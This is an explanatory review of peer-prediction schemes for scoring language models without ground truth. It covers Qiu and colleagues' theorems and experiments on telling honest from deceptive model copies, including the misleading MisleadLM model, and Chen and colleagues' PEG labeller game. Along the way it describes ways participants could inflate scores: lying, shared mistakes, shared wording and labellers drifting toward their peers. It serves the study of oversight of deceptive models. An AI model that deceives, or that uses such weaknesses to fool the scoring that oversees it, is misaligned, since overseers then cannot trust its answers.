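This argument fails if the scoring model doesn't adapt. In the product example, with fixed probabilities, always saying "bad" scored higher than answering honestly. Qiu and colleagues don't train their scoring models during the experiments, so the second claim doesn't apply to them as stated. The three earlier answers in the prompt may help a little, though nothing guarantees that three examples are enough. If both students gave the same stock reply to all three questions, the scoring model may already give that reply a high probability without seeing the source's new answer, so the source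 would gain little by repeating it.

Training the scoring model would bring the experiments closer to the theorem, but it would also give the scoring model an incentive of its own. The theorem is stated for "any agent", which includes scoring models, but the proof covers only participants, and the claim is false for scoring models. In the product example, a perfect scoring model averages about −1.00 per pair when reviewers are honest, because their reports are uncertain. If all reviewers always say the same thing, it gets the highest possible score, 0.

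Schoenebeck and Yu's factor of 3 prevents this from affecting the group's total. With their payments, the total averages 0.10 if reviewers are honest and 0 if they always say the same thing. With Qiu and colleagues' payments, it averages −0.95 if reviewers are honest and 0 if they always say the same thing. Qiu and colleagues say they gave up the guarantee about the total to make the scores more stable. The extra term would depend only on how improbable the target's answer was to begin with, and could easily amount to hundreds of points for an answer of several hundred words. The change could matter if one developer trained the participants and the scoring model together to maximize their combined reward.

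### Can the better informed predict the less informed?

Qiu and colleagues explain their scores with the intuition that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who gets it wrong can't guess the right answer. A well-informed source should therefore help the scoring model predict a poorly informed target, but not the other way round.

Their slides illustrate this with a puzzle from the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4. Even the people who set the test got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but someone who says 3 has no reason to expect others to say 4.

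The first mechanism in the slides uses this difference directly. Two people each give an answer and predict the other's, and if only one predicts correctly, that person is the stronger expert. But if the operator rewards people for predicting others and for being hard to predict, they can do well by predicting honestly and answering at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask only for an answer and use the scoring model to turn it into a prediction.

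This change removes the asymmetry. If a scoring model obeys the rules of probability, then for any answers a and b,

log P(b given a) − log P(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] = log P(a given b) − log P(a).

The left side is what the participant who answered a earns as a source, and it always equals the right side, which is what the participant who answered b earns.

Suppose, for example, that the scoring model assigns each person a 0.8 probability of answering 3 and a 0.2 probability of answering 4. If one person answers 4, the model lowers the probability that the other answers 3 to 0.7, so the person who answered 4 scores log(0.7 / 0.8), or −0.13. An answer of 3 must then lower the probability of 4 from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.175, so the person who answered 3 scores log(0.175 / 0.2), which is also −0.13. The probability of 3 given 4 (0.7) is higher than the probability of 4 given 3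 (0.175) only because 3 was more likely to begin with, and the score subtracts that difference.

A simplified version in the slides adds up P(b given a) without the subtraction. This keeps the asymmetry, but it rewards unusual answers whether or not they are right. If someone answers 17 at random, her answer doesn't make 3 any less likely, and nobody else's answer makes 17 likely. Her lead over a person who says 3 is therefore even larger than the lead of the person who says 4.

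Schoenebeck and Yu use this symmetry in their second mechanism, which pays the target, instead of the source, for the improvement in Alice's forecast. Honesty is still an equilibrium because, under the logarithmic rule, the target's report improves a forecast of the source's report by the same amount. Other scoring rules don't have this property. In one of their examples, the quadratic rule pays the target 0.088 on average for honesty and 0.099 for reporting "2" whenever the truth is "1".

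### Scores for two participants

If there are only two participants and the scoring model is consistent, both get the same score on every question, so the scores can't show which of them is more honest or better informed.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which compares what a participant earns by telling the truth with what the same participant would earn by lying. In the product example, a reviewer who lies about a bad experience lowers her own expected payment from 0.17 to −0.15 and lowers her honest partner's by the same amount. The payments give both of them a reason to be honest, but the operator can't tell from the payments who lied.

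Qiu and colleagues nevertheless report that the scores often distinguish an honest participant from a deceptive one when there are only two. They count this as an advantage over majority voting, which ties whenever two participants disagree. But under the assumptions of Theorem 1, their scores would tie too, so the theorem can't explain these results.

One possible reason is that language models don't follow the rules of probability exactly. In the consistency check on GEM, the two directions agreed closely but not perfectly.

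The earlier answers in the prompts are another possible reason. One prompt contains the source's new answer and its three earlier answers, while the other omits all four. The score therefore measures both how much the source's new answer helps to predict the target's new answer, given everyone's earlier answers, and how much the source's earlier answers help to predict it. The first part is symmetric if both directions use the same examples, but the second doesn't have to be.

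This second part could carry useful information. If an honest participant's earlier answers help the scoring model detect that the other participant's were wrong, the model can predict another wrong answer. A liar's earlier answers might help less. But then the participant would earn points for its earlier answers rather than the one being scored. Giving both prompts the same earlier answers, so that only the new answer differs, would show how much of the gap this explains.

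With more than two participants, scores can differ even if the scoring model is perfectly consistent, because each participant's score is the sum of its links with all the others. With the probabilities from the circle puzzle, two people who both say 3 each get 0.03 from the match, and two who both say 4 each get 0.41. The totals for a group of four are as follows.

| Number who answer 4 | Score for answering 4 | Score for answering 3 |
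|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −0.40 |

A lone person with the right answer scores lowest, but if a second person gives the same answer, those two score highest. Unlike a majority vote, the score rewards agreement more when the answer is rare. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the numbers would be the same if 4 were a rare mistake that two people shared.

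### Scoring an answer against itself

Algorithm 1 as printed has another source of asymmetry. Its loops run over every source and every target, including when both are the same participant, which gives the n²m rounds stated in the text. The proof of Theorem 1 and Algorithm 2, a variant in the appendix, both leave this case out. Qiu and colleagues say they implemented "a version of Algorithm 1", which leaves open whether the reported scores include this case, though the code would show it.

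The difference could be large. An answer predicts itself perfectly, so a scoring model that treats the source and the target as identical gives a score of log 1 − log P(a), or −log P(a), which is higher for less probable answers. In the circle puzzle, this adds 1.61 for answering 4 and 0.22 for answering 3. For a 400-token answer with an average log probability of −0.69 per token (the logarithm of one half), it adds about 277 points. A language model might not predict an exact repeat with certainty, but even partial copying would add a lot to the score.

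Including this case can also remove the incentive to be honest. In the product example, a reviewer who had a good experience loses 0.25 per honest peer by reporting "bad". But because "bad" is the rarer report, she also gains 1.27 for predicting herself, so she scores higher by lying when she has five or fewer peers.

### Theorem 2: when priors differ

Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a common prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. Models learn from different data, so they start from different probabilities. Theorem 2 instead assumes that each participant and each scoring model has a prior drawn at random from a population of priors.

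The theorem applies to Algorithm 2, which averages the scoring models' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Algorithm 1 averages the logarithms instead, which gives one very low forecast much more influence. If two scoring models give an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, Algorithm 2 uses their average, 0.255, while Algorithm 1 in effect uses their geometric mean, about 0.07. Qiu and colleagues consider the difference minor and Algorithm 1 sufficient in practice.

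Two numbers limit how much the probabilities can vary. I₀ is the largest pointwise mutual information, positive or negative, that any prior in the population gives to any pair of answers. L₀ is the largest difference between the log probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. If |A| is the number of possible answers, the theorem requires the number of participants n and the number of scoring models m each to be at least

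[16 (I₀ + L₀) / ε] × log [(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ].

Then, with probability 1 − δ, honesty is an equilibrium to within ε, meaning that no participant can raise its average payment by more than ε by being dishonest while the others are honest.

Suppose I₀ and L₀ are both 2.5, so that no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of about 12, and no two priors differ by more than that factor. Let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.05. For a question with four options, the formula requires about 3,900 participants and the same number of scoring models, which means roughly 59 billion forecasts per question. Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one scoring model.

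The formula may also give numbers that are too small. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. Under this bound, halving the error takes a sample four times as large, so one would expect ε² in the formula. The appendix gives a term with ε² and attributes it to the theorem, but the printed theorem has ε. Replacing ε with ε² throughout the formula gives much larger numbers.

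| Possible answers | Required number with ε | Required number with ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 3,900 | 51,000 |
| Any text of up to 1,023 characters | 4 million | 40 million |

The numbers for text are based on I₀ + L₀ still being 5, which is optimistic. A long answer that is very improbable on its own becomes much more likely once the scoring model has seen a near copy of it, so I₀ could be in the hundreds. The required number grows at least in proportion.

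An ε of 0.1 also isn't very strict. In the product example, a reviewer who says "good" without trying the product earns only about 0.07 less, on average, than one who tries it and reports honestly. A guarantee that allows gains of up to 0.1 from dishonesty could therefore hold even if the lazy reviewer earned more than the honest one.

The proof is also open to doubt because it compares the scoring models' forecasts with the geometric mean of the priors. That comparison suits Algorithm 1 better than Algorithm 2, and adding more scoring models doesn't make an ordinary average approach a geometric mean.

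The other doubt is about participants with unusual priors. The proof first assumes that every participant's prior equals the population's average, then averages over the other participants to remove this assumption. But this averaging doesn't change a participant's own beliefs. The reviewer who trusted the manufacturer had a prior of 0.95 while the operator used 0.8, and she expected to score better by hiding her bad experience. If thousands of scoring models with an average prior of 0.8 replace the operator, their forecasts will settle near his, and she will still expect to gain by lying.

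## Do the scores separate honest from deceptive answers, and right from wrong ones?

Theorem 1 describes participants that try to get the highest score they can. Ordinary language models have not been trained on these scores, so the theory alone gives no reason to expect the scores to work on them, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. They tested whether the scores work anyway, and found quite different results for honesty and correctness.

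### The questions and the participants

Qiu and colleagues combined seven public question sets, ranging from school science and reading comprehension to competition mathematics and professional exams. This gave them 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, all with answers that a program can check. They rewrote the questions so that participants had to answer in their own words, and they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

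To study honesty, Qiu and colleagues ran several copies of the same model with two different prompts. The honest copies got only the question. The prompt for the deceptive copies asked for false but extremely convincing answers, supposedly for an ethics-approved psychology study. Qiu and colleagues also wrote the opening of the deceptive copies' replies, in which the model agrees to take part, and then used a model to delete any admission that the answer was false.

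The participants were copies of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 27B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The scoring models were generally much smaller, from SmolLM with 135 million parameters (135M) to Qwen2.5 with 7 billion.

Using copies of one model keeps ability constant but not writing style, because only the deceptive copies had instructions to write in a dry, factual manner and cite academic sources. A scoring model could therefore distinguish the groups partly by style.

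### A worked example

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the method with a law question about when the "best evidence rule", which covers how to prove what a document contains, does not apply. Eve is deceptive, and Ruth and Grace are honest. Each row shows what one participant earns as the source.

| Source | Total | Predicting Grace | Predicting Ruth | Predicting Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 34.9 | 14.8 | 15.9 | 4.2 |
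| Grace | 33.8 | 24.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Eve | −16.7 | −5.0 | −16.4 | 4.7 |

Eve's answer introduces a mind-reading specialist, and the scoring model predicts the honest answers worse after reading it. Her total is by far the lowest, as it should be. But Ruth and Grace have almost the same total, even though they chose different options and at least one of them must be wrong.

The totals include each participant's score for predicting her own answer, which the proof of Theorem 1 leaves out. Without these self-prediction scores, Ruth's lead over Grace grows from 1.1 points to 9.5. In the table, Ruth's answer adds 14.8 points to the prediction of Grace's, while Grace's adds only 1.3 to the prediction of Ruth's. A scoring model that followed the rules of probability would give the same number in both directions, apart from the effect of the earlier answers in its prompts. If these numbers are typical,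 the theory doesn't account for much of what the scores measure.

### Measuring resistance to deception

To measure how well the scores reveal deception, Qiu and colleagues fit a *logistic regression*, which turns a participant's score into a probability that the participant is honest. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth. If the regression gives a participant an 80% chance of being honest, the loss is 0.22 if the participant is honest and 1.61 if not. When half the participants are honest, predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, so a lower average means the scores carry some information about honesty.

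The loss fell as the number of participants rose from 2 to 16. It also tended to fall as the scoring model got smaller, a pattern that Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling. SmolLM 135M did better as a scoring model than the 7B Qwen model did as an LLM judge.

Qiu and colleagues report that judges got worse as the participants became larger relative to them, and did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. They also report that peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scoring model.

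The differences are modest, though. Judging by the axes of the plots, the highest loss was about 0.75 with Llama participants and 0.70 with either Gemma model. Giving the truth a probability of 0.47 every time, which is only slightly worse than guessing, would produce a loss of 0.75. With the 27B Gemma participants, which are 200 times the size of the smallest scoring model, no method's loss was much below 0.52, equivalent to giving the truth a probability of about 0.59.

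It is also unclear whether a loss above 0.69 means that the small judges consistently gave liars higher marks or that their marks were just erratic. If a judge consistently favored liars, an ordinary logistic regression would learn to treat high marks as a sign of lying, and the loss would be *low*. A high loss on new questions could instead mean that the judge's marks had no stable relationship with honesty. Qiu and colleagues say the metric shows how well scores "positively predict" honesty, but they don't explain how it handles a reversed relationship.

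The judges were weak baselines in any case. Each judge saw one answer at a time and replied with a whole number from 1 to 10, without any reasoning. The 360M judge gave almost every answer close to full marks, with averages between about 9.2 and 10. Qiu and colleagues also tried giving the judges graded examples, three for SmolLM and six for Qwen, and the results were similar. The scoring model always sees the other participants' answers but the judges didn't, and the comparison would be fairer if they had.

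Peer prediction and grading by a judge model take about the same computing time on a small scale. Qiu and colleagues estimate 20 to 80 hours on one GPU to score two 8B participants on the whole dataset with a 7B scoring model, and 10 to 30 hours for a 7B judge to grade one participant. With more participants, peer prediction takes more computing time, because it scores every pair.

### Similarity and naturally learned deception

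Qiu and colleagues raise the possibility that honest answers score well only because honest participants are in the majority and resemble one another. To test this, they used an honest and a deceptive copy of each of three unrelated models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so that neither side had a majority. Smaller scoring models still resisted deception better than larger ones.

This is good evidence against a simple majority effect, but the similarity of answers within each group could still affect the scores. Three honest participants who know the answer will all give the same one, while three liars may each invent something different. The honest answers then predict one another better even though the groups are the same size. On a question where people tend to make the same mistake, the wrong answers could match instead.

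Lying on instruction may not resemble deception that a model picks up in training, so Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 7B that learned to mislead people when Wen and others trained it on human feedback in 2024. The original Llama 2 7B was the honest participant. Again, smaller scoring models did better.

The MisleadLM result is more convincing than the results from prompted lies, because nobody told the model to lie. But it comes from a single model, and training on human feedback can change how a model writes as well as whether it tells the truth. Separating these two effects would require a version of Llama 2 that had similar training but stayed honest.

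All these comparisons are between different participants. Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive answers from the same participant, which is the comparison Theorem 1 is about. With Llama 3.1 8B participants and a 360M scoring model, honest answers scored higher on average.

### Honest and deceptive copies head to head

The simplest test uses only one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model. Here are some of the results, as the percentage of questions on which the honest copy scored higher.

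| Scoring model | Mistral 7B participants | Qwen2.5 7B participants | Qwen2.5 3B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 67 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70 | 44 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74 | 80 | 76 |

In the pairings that Qiu and colleagues tried, the honest copy won on between 44% and 81% of questions. Most of these rates are high enough to be useful. If the honest copy wins 70% of the time and the questions are independent, it wins a majority of 25 questions about 98% of the time.

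Inverse scaling is hard to see in this table. The 0.5B and 1.5B models do well and the 3B model does badly, but the 7B Qwen model does well again, with the highest average over all six participant models, at 74%. Mistral 7B, which is the same size, does much worse. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size. This is also a problem for the plots of inverse scaling, where the two smallest scoring models are from the SmolLM family and all the larger ones are from Qwen.

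When the 3B Qwen model scored 7B Qwen participants, the deceptive copy scored higher than the honest one on 56% of questions. Adding questions would make this error more certain, and over a thousand independent questions, the deceptive copy would almost always score higher on most of them.

Theorem 1 can't explain either the successes or the failures here, because a consistent scoring model would give both copies the same score.

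### Right and wrong answers

Separating right answers from wrong ones is a harder test for the scores. Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly the scores correlated with correctness for answers from three small Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. A negative correlation means right answers tend to score lower.

| Size of scoring model or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.035 |
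| 360M | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction works better than the judge up to 0.5B parameters and worse from 1B upwards. At 7B, right answers score lower than wrong ones on average. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.171 to −0.148, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 0.5B scoring model narrowly beats judges of up to 3B, at 0.195 against 0.185, a result that Qiu and colleagues emphasize. But the best judge overall does better than the best scoring model. A third method, based on consistency, reached 0.151 at 7B and did worse at every smaller size.

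They attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, which lowers the correlation even if the score separates right from wrong answers perfectly. This explains only a small part of why they are low. If the scores followed a normal distribution and the top half were exactly the right answers, the correlation would still be about 0.80. Heavy-tailed scores would lower it further, as would pooling questions whose scores have very different ranges.

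A correlation is easier to interpret as the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one. If half the answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a correlation of 0.195 means a right answer outscores a wrong one about 61% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the figure would be 64% for the 7B judge and 41% for the 7B scoring model. Separation this weak might still help to compare two models over thousands of questions, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a particular answer is right.

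### Scores and accuracy by subject

The results look much better when Qiu and colleagues average over whole domains. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as participants and Mistral 7B as the scoring model. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50 overall, 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 0.33 in other domains. It reached 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

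These numbers don't directly measure whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues give 123 domains for the scientific group and 132 for the rest. The total, 255, is three times the 85 domains, so each data point is evidently one of the three models in one domain. Part of the correlation may therefore come from some domains being easier than others. If most participants get the questions in a domain right, their answers will resemble one another, and both scores and accuracy will be high. That could happen even if right and wrong answers to the same question always scored the same. The figures for individual subjects also rest on fewer points, since each subject covers only some of the 85 domains.

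Comparing models within a domain avoids this problem. Qiu and colleagues also did this and found that, for every pair of models, the gap in scores correlated positively with the gap in accuracy. Larger Llama models also tended to get higher scores. This is better evidence that peer prediction can rank models, although telling an 8B model from a 405B model of the same family is a fairly easy test.

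How well the scores detected deception also varied by subject. With a 360M scoring model and Llama 3.1 8B participants, they did better in domains where the average score was higher, and these were mostly scientific. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models start from more similar priors in these subjects, so Theorem 2 requires fewer participants. But a mathematics question also tends to have one answer and a standard way of reaching it, so honest participants write similar things. Honest history essays can take many forms, so one good essay may not help much in predicting another.

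### Why would a smaller scoring model do better?

Qiu and colleagues compare the scoring model to a juror, the source to an informant and the target to a defendant. A juror who can work out the truth alone hardly needs the informant, but one who can't has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a question has four options and the target gives the right answer. A scoring model that can only guess gives this answer a probability of 0.25. An honest source raises it to 0.7 and scores 1.03, while a deceptive source lowers it to 0.1 and scores −0.92. A scoring model that can solve the question starts at 0.85, and the two sources move it only to 0.9 and 0.8. Their scores are then 0.06 and −0.06, a gap that differences in wording could easily hide.

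This is consistent with part of the theory. In Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, Chloe's payment depends on what she adds to Alice's knowledge, so she earns less if Alice knows more. That would explain why an honest source's advantage shrinks as the scoring model improves, but not why it reversed when the 3B Qwen model scored 7B Qwen participants.

The theorems also assume that the scoring model's probabilities are accurate. If larger models predict other models' answers more accurately, they should meet this assumption better and give more reliable scores. Qiu and colleagues don't report whether larger models predict more accurately, but they could easily check, because the unused reward for the scoring model in Algorithm 1 measures this.

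Larger models aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models made worse probability forecasts for quantities that grow at an accelerating rate but may suddenly change course. Predicting a student's written answer is a very different task, so their finding doesn't show that larger models would be worse at it. Xu and colleagues were similarly surprised that GEM got worse at detecting damaged reviews after they trained its scoring model on more reviews.

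Another explanation is that small models rely more on repetition. After reading one answer, a small model might mainly raise the probability of the same words appearing again. This would reward honest answers to a science question, because they share technical terms and a conclusion. Paraphrasing the answers before scoring them would show how much of the advantage depends on shared wording.

Larger scoring models may also be better at detecting liars, which could raise the liars' scores. The prompt includes three earlier answers from the source. If the scoring model infers from them that the source always answers wrongly, and the four options are equally likely, the next lie rules one out and raises the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/3, which earns the liar 0.29. A scoring model that treated the lie as true would have penalized it. Theorem 1 is about a participant who starts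 lying when the scoring model expects honesty, whereas the deceptive copies in these experiments lied every time.

The negative correlation with correctness may have a simpler cause. Small participants get many hard questions wrong, and they may make the same mistakes. In the circle puzzle, a lone right answer scored lowest even though the scoring model's probabilities were perfectly consistent. A 7B scoring model that is good at identifying which answers belong together could therefore give shared mistakes high scores. If so, the correlation should be positive on questions that most participants got right and negative on the others. Qiu and colleagues don't separate these two groups of questions.

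### Choosing a scoring model takes labels

An operator cannot tell from theory or model size which scoring model to use, so Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers and choosing the one that works best. They say they did this for their main experiments on deception. The method therefore needs some labels to choose the model, but none to score new answers after that.

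The choice of model makes a large difference. In the test of correctness, going from a 0.5B model to a 7B model changes the correlation from 0.195 to −0.160. An operator without labels might reasonably pick the largest model they trust, and they couldn't detect the problem from the scores.

Qiu and colleagues found that groups of scoring models tended to detect deception better than their best member, and that larger groups gained more. They weighted each model by its size raised to a power, and finding the best power required labels showing which participants were honest. The best power was −1, which gives SmolLM 135M about 52 times the weight of a 7B model. Other powers gave worse results, and adding models could then even reduce performance. They present the gains as support for Theorem 2, but that theorem weights all the scoring models equally.

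The operator can also use the labelled tasks to choose an LLM judge, which makes the judge a stronger competitor to peer prediction. For correctness, the operator would choose the 7B judge over every scoring model that Qiu and colleagues tried. Peer prediction has the advantage only if every trustworthy judge is much weaker than the participants. But then the labelled tasks will probably be easier than the ones the operator cares about, and the best scoring model for easy tasks may not be the best for hard ones. The juror explanation implies that the best choice of scoring model depends on how hard the questions are for that model.

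Qiu and colleagues suggest checking whether a new model is a real improvement by using it and its immediate predecessor as participants. With only those two, a consistent scoring model would produce a tie, so the operator would have to add other models.

No independent replication of these experiments appears to have been published by October 2026, nor any test of this mechanism on models released in 2025 or 2026. The largest participant, Llama 3.1 405B, is from 2024, and the tests of deception used models no larger than 27B parameters. Xu, Lu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of text metrics covers related scores, but it doesn't test whether a tiny scoring model can detect when a much stronger model is lying.

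## How can a panel of models be rewarded for honest verdicts?

Whether Qiu and colleagues' scores work can depend on the choice of scoring model, and an operator needs some correct answers to choose well. The operator doesn't need a scoring model if participants only judge whether a given answer is right. There are then only two possible reports, so a simple count over several questions shows how one participant's reports relate to another's.

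*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds a scheme called PEG on this idea. One model, the generator, answers a batch of questions. Three labellers ("discriminators" in the paper) mark each answer "correct" or "incorrect", and the majority label becomes the panel's verdict. Each labeller's reward depends on how its labels relate to those of the other two across the batch. The operator asks the generator for either a right or a wrong answer, and the generator earns a point if the verdict matches the request.

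### The consensus game

PEG responds to an earlier scheme that rewards agreement, described in *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023). That paper starts from the observation that a language model can contradict itself, because the answer it is most likely to give to a question may not be the one it judges correct when asked whether a particular answer is right.

Their game is meant to reconcile the two. A coin toss selects "correct" or "incorrect". The generator receives the result and picks a matching answer from a fixed list. The discriminator receives only the answer and guesses the result of the toss. Both get one point if the guess is right.

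Jacob and colleagues point out that the players can score perfectly without telling the truth. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could say "Nairobi" when told to answer correctly and "Honolulu" when told to answer incorrectly. If the discriminator interprets the answers the same way, both players score every time, and neither can gain by changing alone. To discourage this, Jacob and colleagues penalize each player more the further it moves from the model's original probabilities. The method therefore relies on the original model for the truth, and the game only resolves contradictions in that model's answers.

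The game can help a lot when a model gets some questions right only by choosing an answer directly and others only by judging answers. On reading questions from high-school exams, Llama 13B scored 47.9% when it chose answers directly, 55.1% when it judged them, and 62.8% after playing the game. But on a test of helpful, honest and harmless replies, judging alone scored 69.2%, while the game scored only 61.1% with its standard settings.

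Chen and colleagues object that a discriminator may earn more by approving an answer it judges to be wrong, just as the disappointed reviewer expected to earn more by hiding her bad experience.

### The determinant payment

Chen and colleagues use the payment rule from Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). Suppose a batch has eight answers. The operator splits them into two sets of four. For each pair of labellers, the operator makes a two-by-two table of their labels in each set. Let a be the number of answers that both labellers call "correct" and d the number that both call "incorrect", with b and c counting the two kinds of disagreement. The *determinant* of the table is ad − bc. The payment for the pair is the product of its two determinants, and each labeller receives the sum of its payments with all its peers.

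Here are some payments when the peer calls two answers "correct" and two "incorrect" in each set.

| Labeller's behaviour | Determinants | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same label as the peer | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| Disagrees with the peer on one answer | 2 and 4 | 8 |
| Always says "correct" | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the opposite label | −4 and −4 | 16 |

A labeller that always says "correct" gets zero reward whatever its peers do, so everyone gets zero in the uninformative equilibrium where all labellers do this. As with mutual information, inverting every label earns the same reward as labelling honestly.

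The payment uses two sets because a determinant can be positive or negative. Squaring a single determinant would remove the sign, but two labellers who tossed coins would earn 3 points on average from a set of four. When determinants from separate sets are multiplied, they earn zero on average. The average payment cannot be negative, but individual payments can be, although Chen and colleagues say they never are.

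Labellers earn very few points on easy questions. Two labellers who always agree and call half of all answers "correct" earn 9 points per batch on average, less than the 16 they would earn if both sets were always balanced. If they call 90% of answers "correct", the average falls to about 1.2, and they earn zero in 88% of batches because at least one set contains only one kind of label.

### Why honesty pays

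Kong proves that the payment is *dominantly truthful*, meaning that honest reporting maximizes a participant's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. If at least one peer with related judgments is honest, honesty is also strictly better than any other strategy except relabeling. This result is stronger than the theorems of Miller and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues, which show only that honesty is best if everyone else is honest.

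For two labels, the proof is short. Suppose a labeller flips a share s of the verdicts it believes should be "correct" and a share t of those it believes should be "incorrect". This multiplies the determinant of the expected table by 1 − s − t, and the expected payment by (1 − s − t)². The payment factor reaches its maximum of 1 only if the labeller is honest or flips every verdict. If it approves half of the answers it thinks are wrong and is otherwise honest, the factor is a quarter. The peers' behaviour affects the payment that this factor multiplies, but not which strategy is best.

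The method needs only twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so four are enough for two labels. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of questions can give an estimate of ordinary mutual information that is exactly right on average. The operator doesn't need to know a prior, and the participants don't need to share one.

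Kong needs three other assumptions. The questions must be similar, meaning that the same joint probabilities describe the participants' judgments on every question. Each participant must use the same strategy throughout. The participants must not communicate, so that nothing in a report helps predict a peer's report except the participant's own judgment. Two labellers that ignored the question and approved only long answers would violate the last assumption, and they could earn the full 16 points.

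### When the payment tracks accuracy

Dominant truthfulness concerns only honesty, but Kong's second theorem concerns accuracy. It also assumes that participants' errors are independent given the ground truth. If at least three participants are informative, the difference between any two participants' expected payments is proportional to the difference in how closely their reports follow the ground truth, as measured by the squared determinant. Two participants aren't enough because the payment is symmetric, so they would always earn the same.

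Suppose half the answers are right, and each labeller is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. One labeller judges 90% of all answers correctly, and the other two each judge 70% correctly. With two sets of four, the expected payments are as follows.

| Labeller's accuracy | All errors independent | The two weaker labellers always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 70% | 1.15 | 9.92 |
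| 70% | 1.15 | 9.92 |

When all three labellers are honest and their errors are independent, the payments show which one is best without any ground truth. But if the two weaker labellers make all the same mistakes, each earns more than five times as much as the best one, even though all three are still honest.

Chen and colleagues argue that their labellers' errors are independent because the models process the answers separately. This prevents copying, but separate models can still make the same mistake, so independence has to be tested empirically. Two of the three labellers, Qwen2.5 7B and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, belong to the same family. Qwen2.5 7B is also the generator, so it grades answers from a copy of itself.

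### What the updates do

In PEG, the operator records the probability that each model calls each answer "correct", then adjusts the recorded probabilities to raise the payment, without retraining the models. Chen and colleagues ran ten rounds of adjustments on each batch of eight. Once the models had supplied their initial probabilities, adjusting them for a whole dataset took less than 20 seconds on one graphics card.

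These repeated adjustments undermine the assumption that labellers don't communicate. If a labeller matches its peer's label on one answer in a set of four instead of contradicting it, the determinant rises by the number of other answers in the set to which the peer gave the opposite label. So if the other set's determinant is positive, matching never lowers the payment and usually raises it, whether or not the peer is right. A labeller that reports only once, without knowing its peers' labels, can't take advantage of this. But the operator's adjustments depend on the peers' labels for the same answers, so they can change a labeller's labels to match its peers' one answer at a time. Such changes also break the assumption that a labeller uses a single strategy for all questions.

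Chen and colleagues prove that, with these updates, each participant's average payment approaches that of the best fixed policy, and the labellers' policies converge to an honest equilibrium. Both results assume that the labellers start and stay near an honest policy, and that the payment is concave there, meaning that its graph never curves upward.

The determinant payment doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because (1 − s − t)² curves upward. Updates that start near honesty may still end there, since the payment rises as a labeller flips fewer verdicts. But if s + t is greater than 1 at the start, the payment rises as the labeller flips more verdicts, until it inverts all of them. Whether PEG moves towards the truth therefore depends on the original models, much as it does in the consensus game.

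### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested PEG on school science questions (ARC), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The labellers were three models with about 7 billion parameters each, all released by early 2025. Every baseline also took a majority vote among these models. The table also shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 alone when judging candidate answers before any updates.

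| Question set | Best baseline | Qwen2.5 alone | PEG majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 16.1% | 22.5% |

On the first three sets, Qwen2.5 alone beats every baseline, because the two weaker models make the vote less accurate. Compared with Qwen2.5 alone, PEG gains 4.1 points on ARC-Challenge instead of 9.0, and 8.0 on MMLU instead of 10.8.

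In the paper's results, Qwen2.5 starts out as the strongest of the three models on three of the four sets and finishes as the least accurate on those same sets, though only by about a point. The paper's text describes nearly the opposite, with Qwen2.5 as the weakest model at first and the most accurate after PEG.

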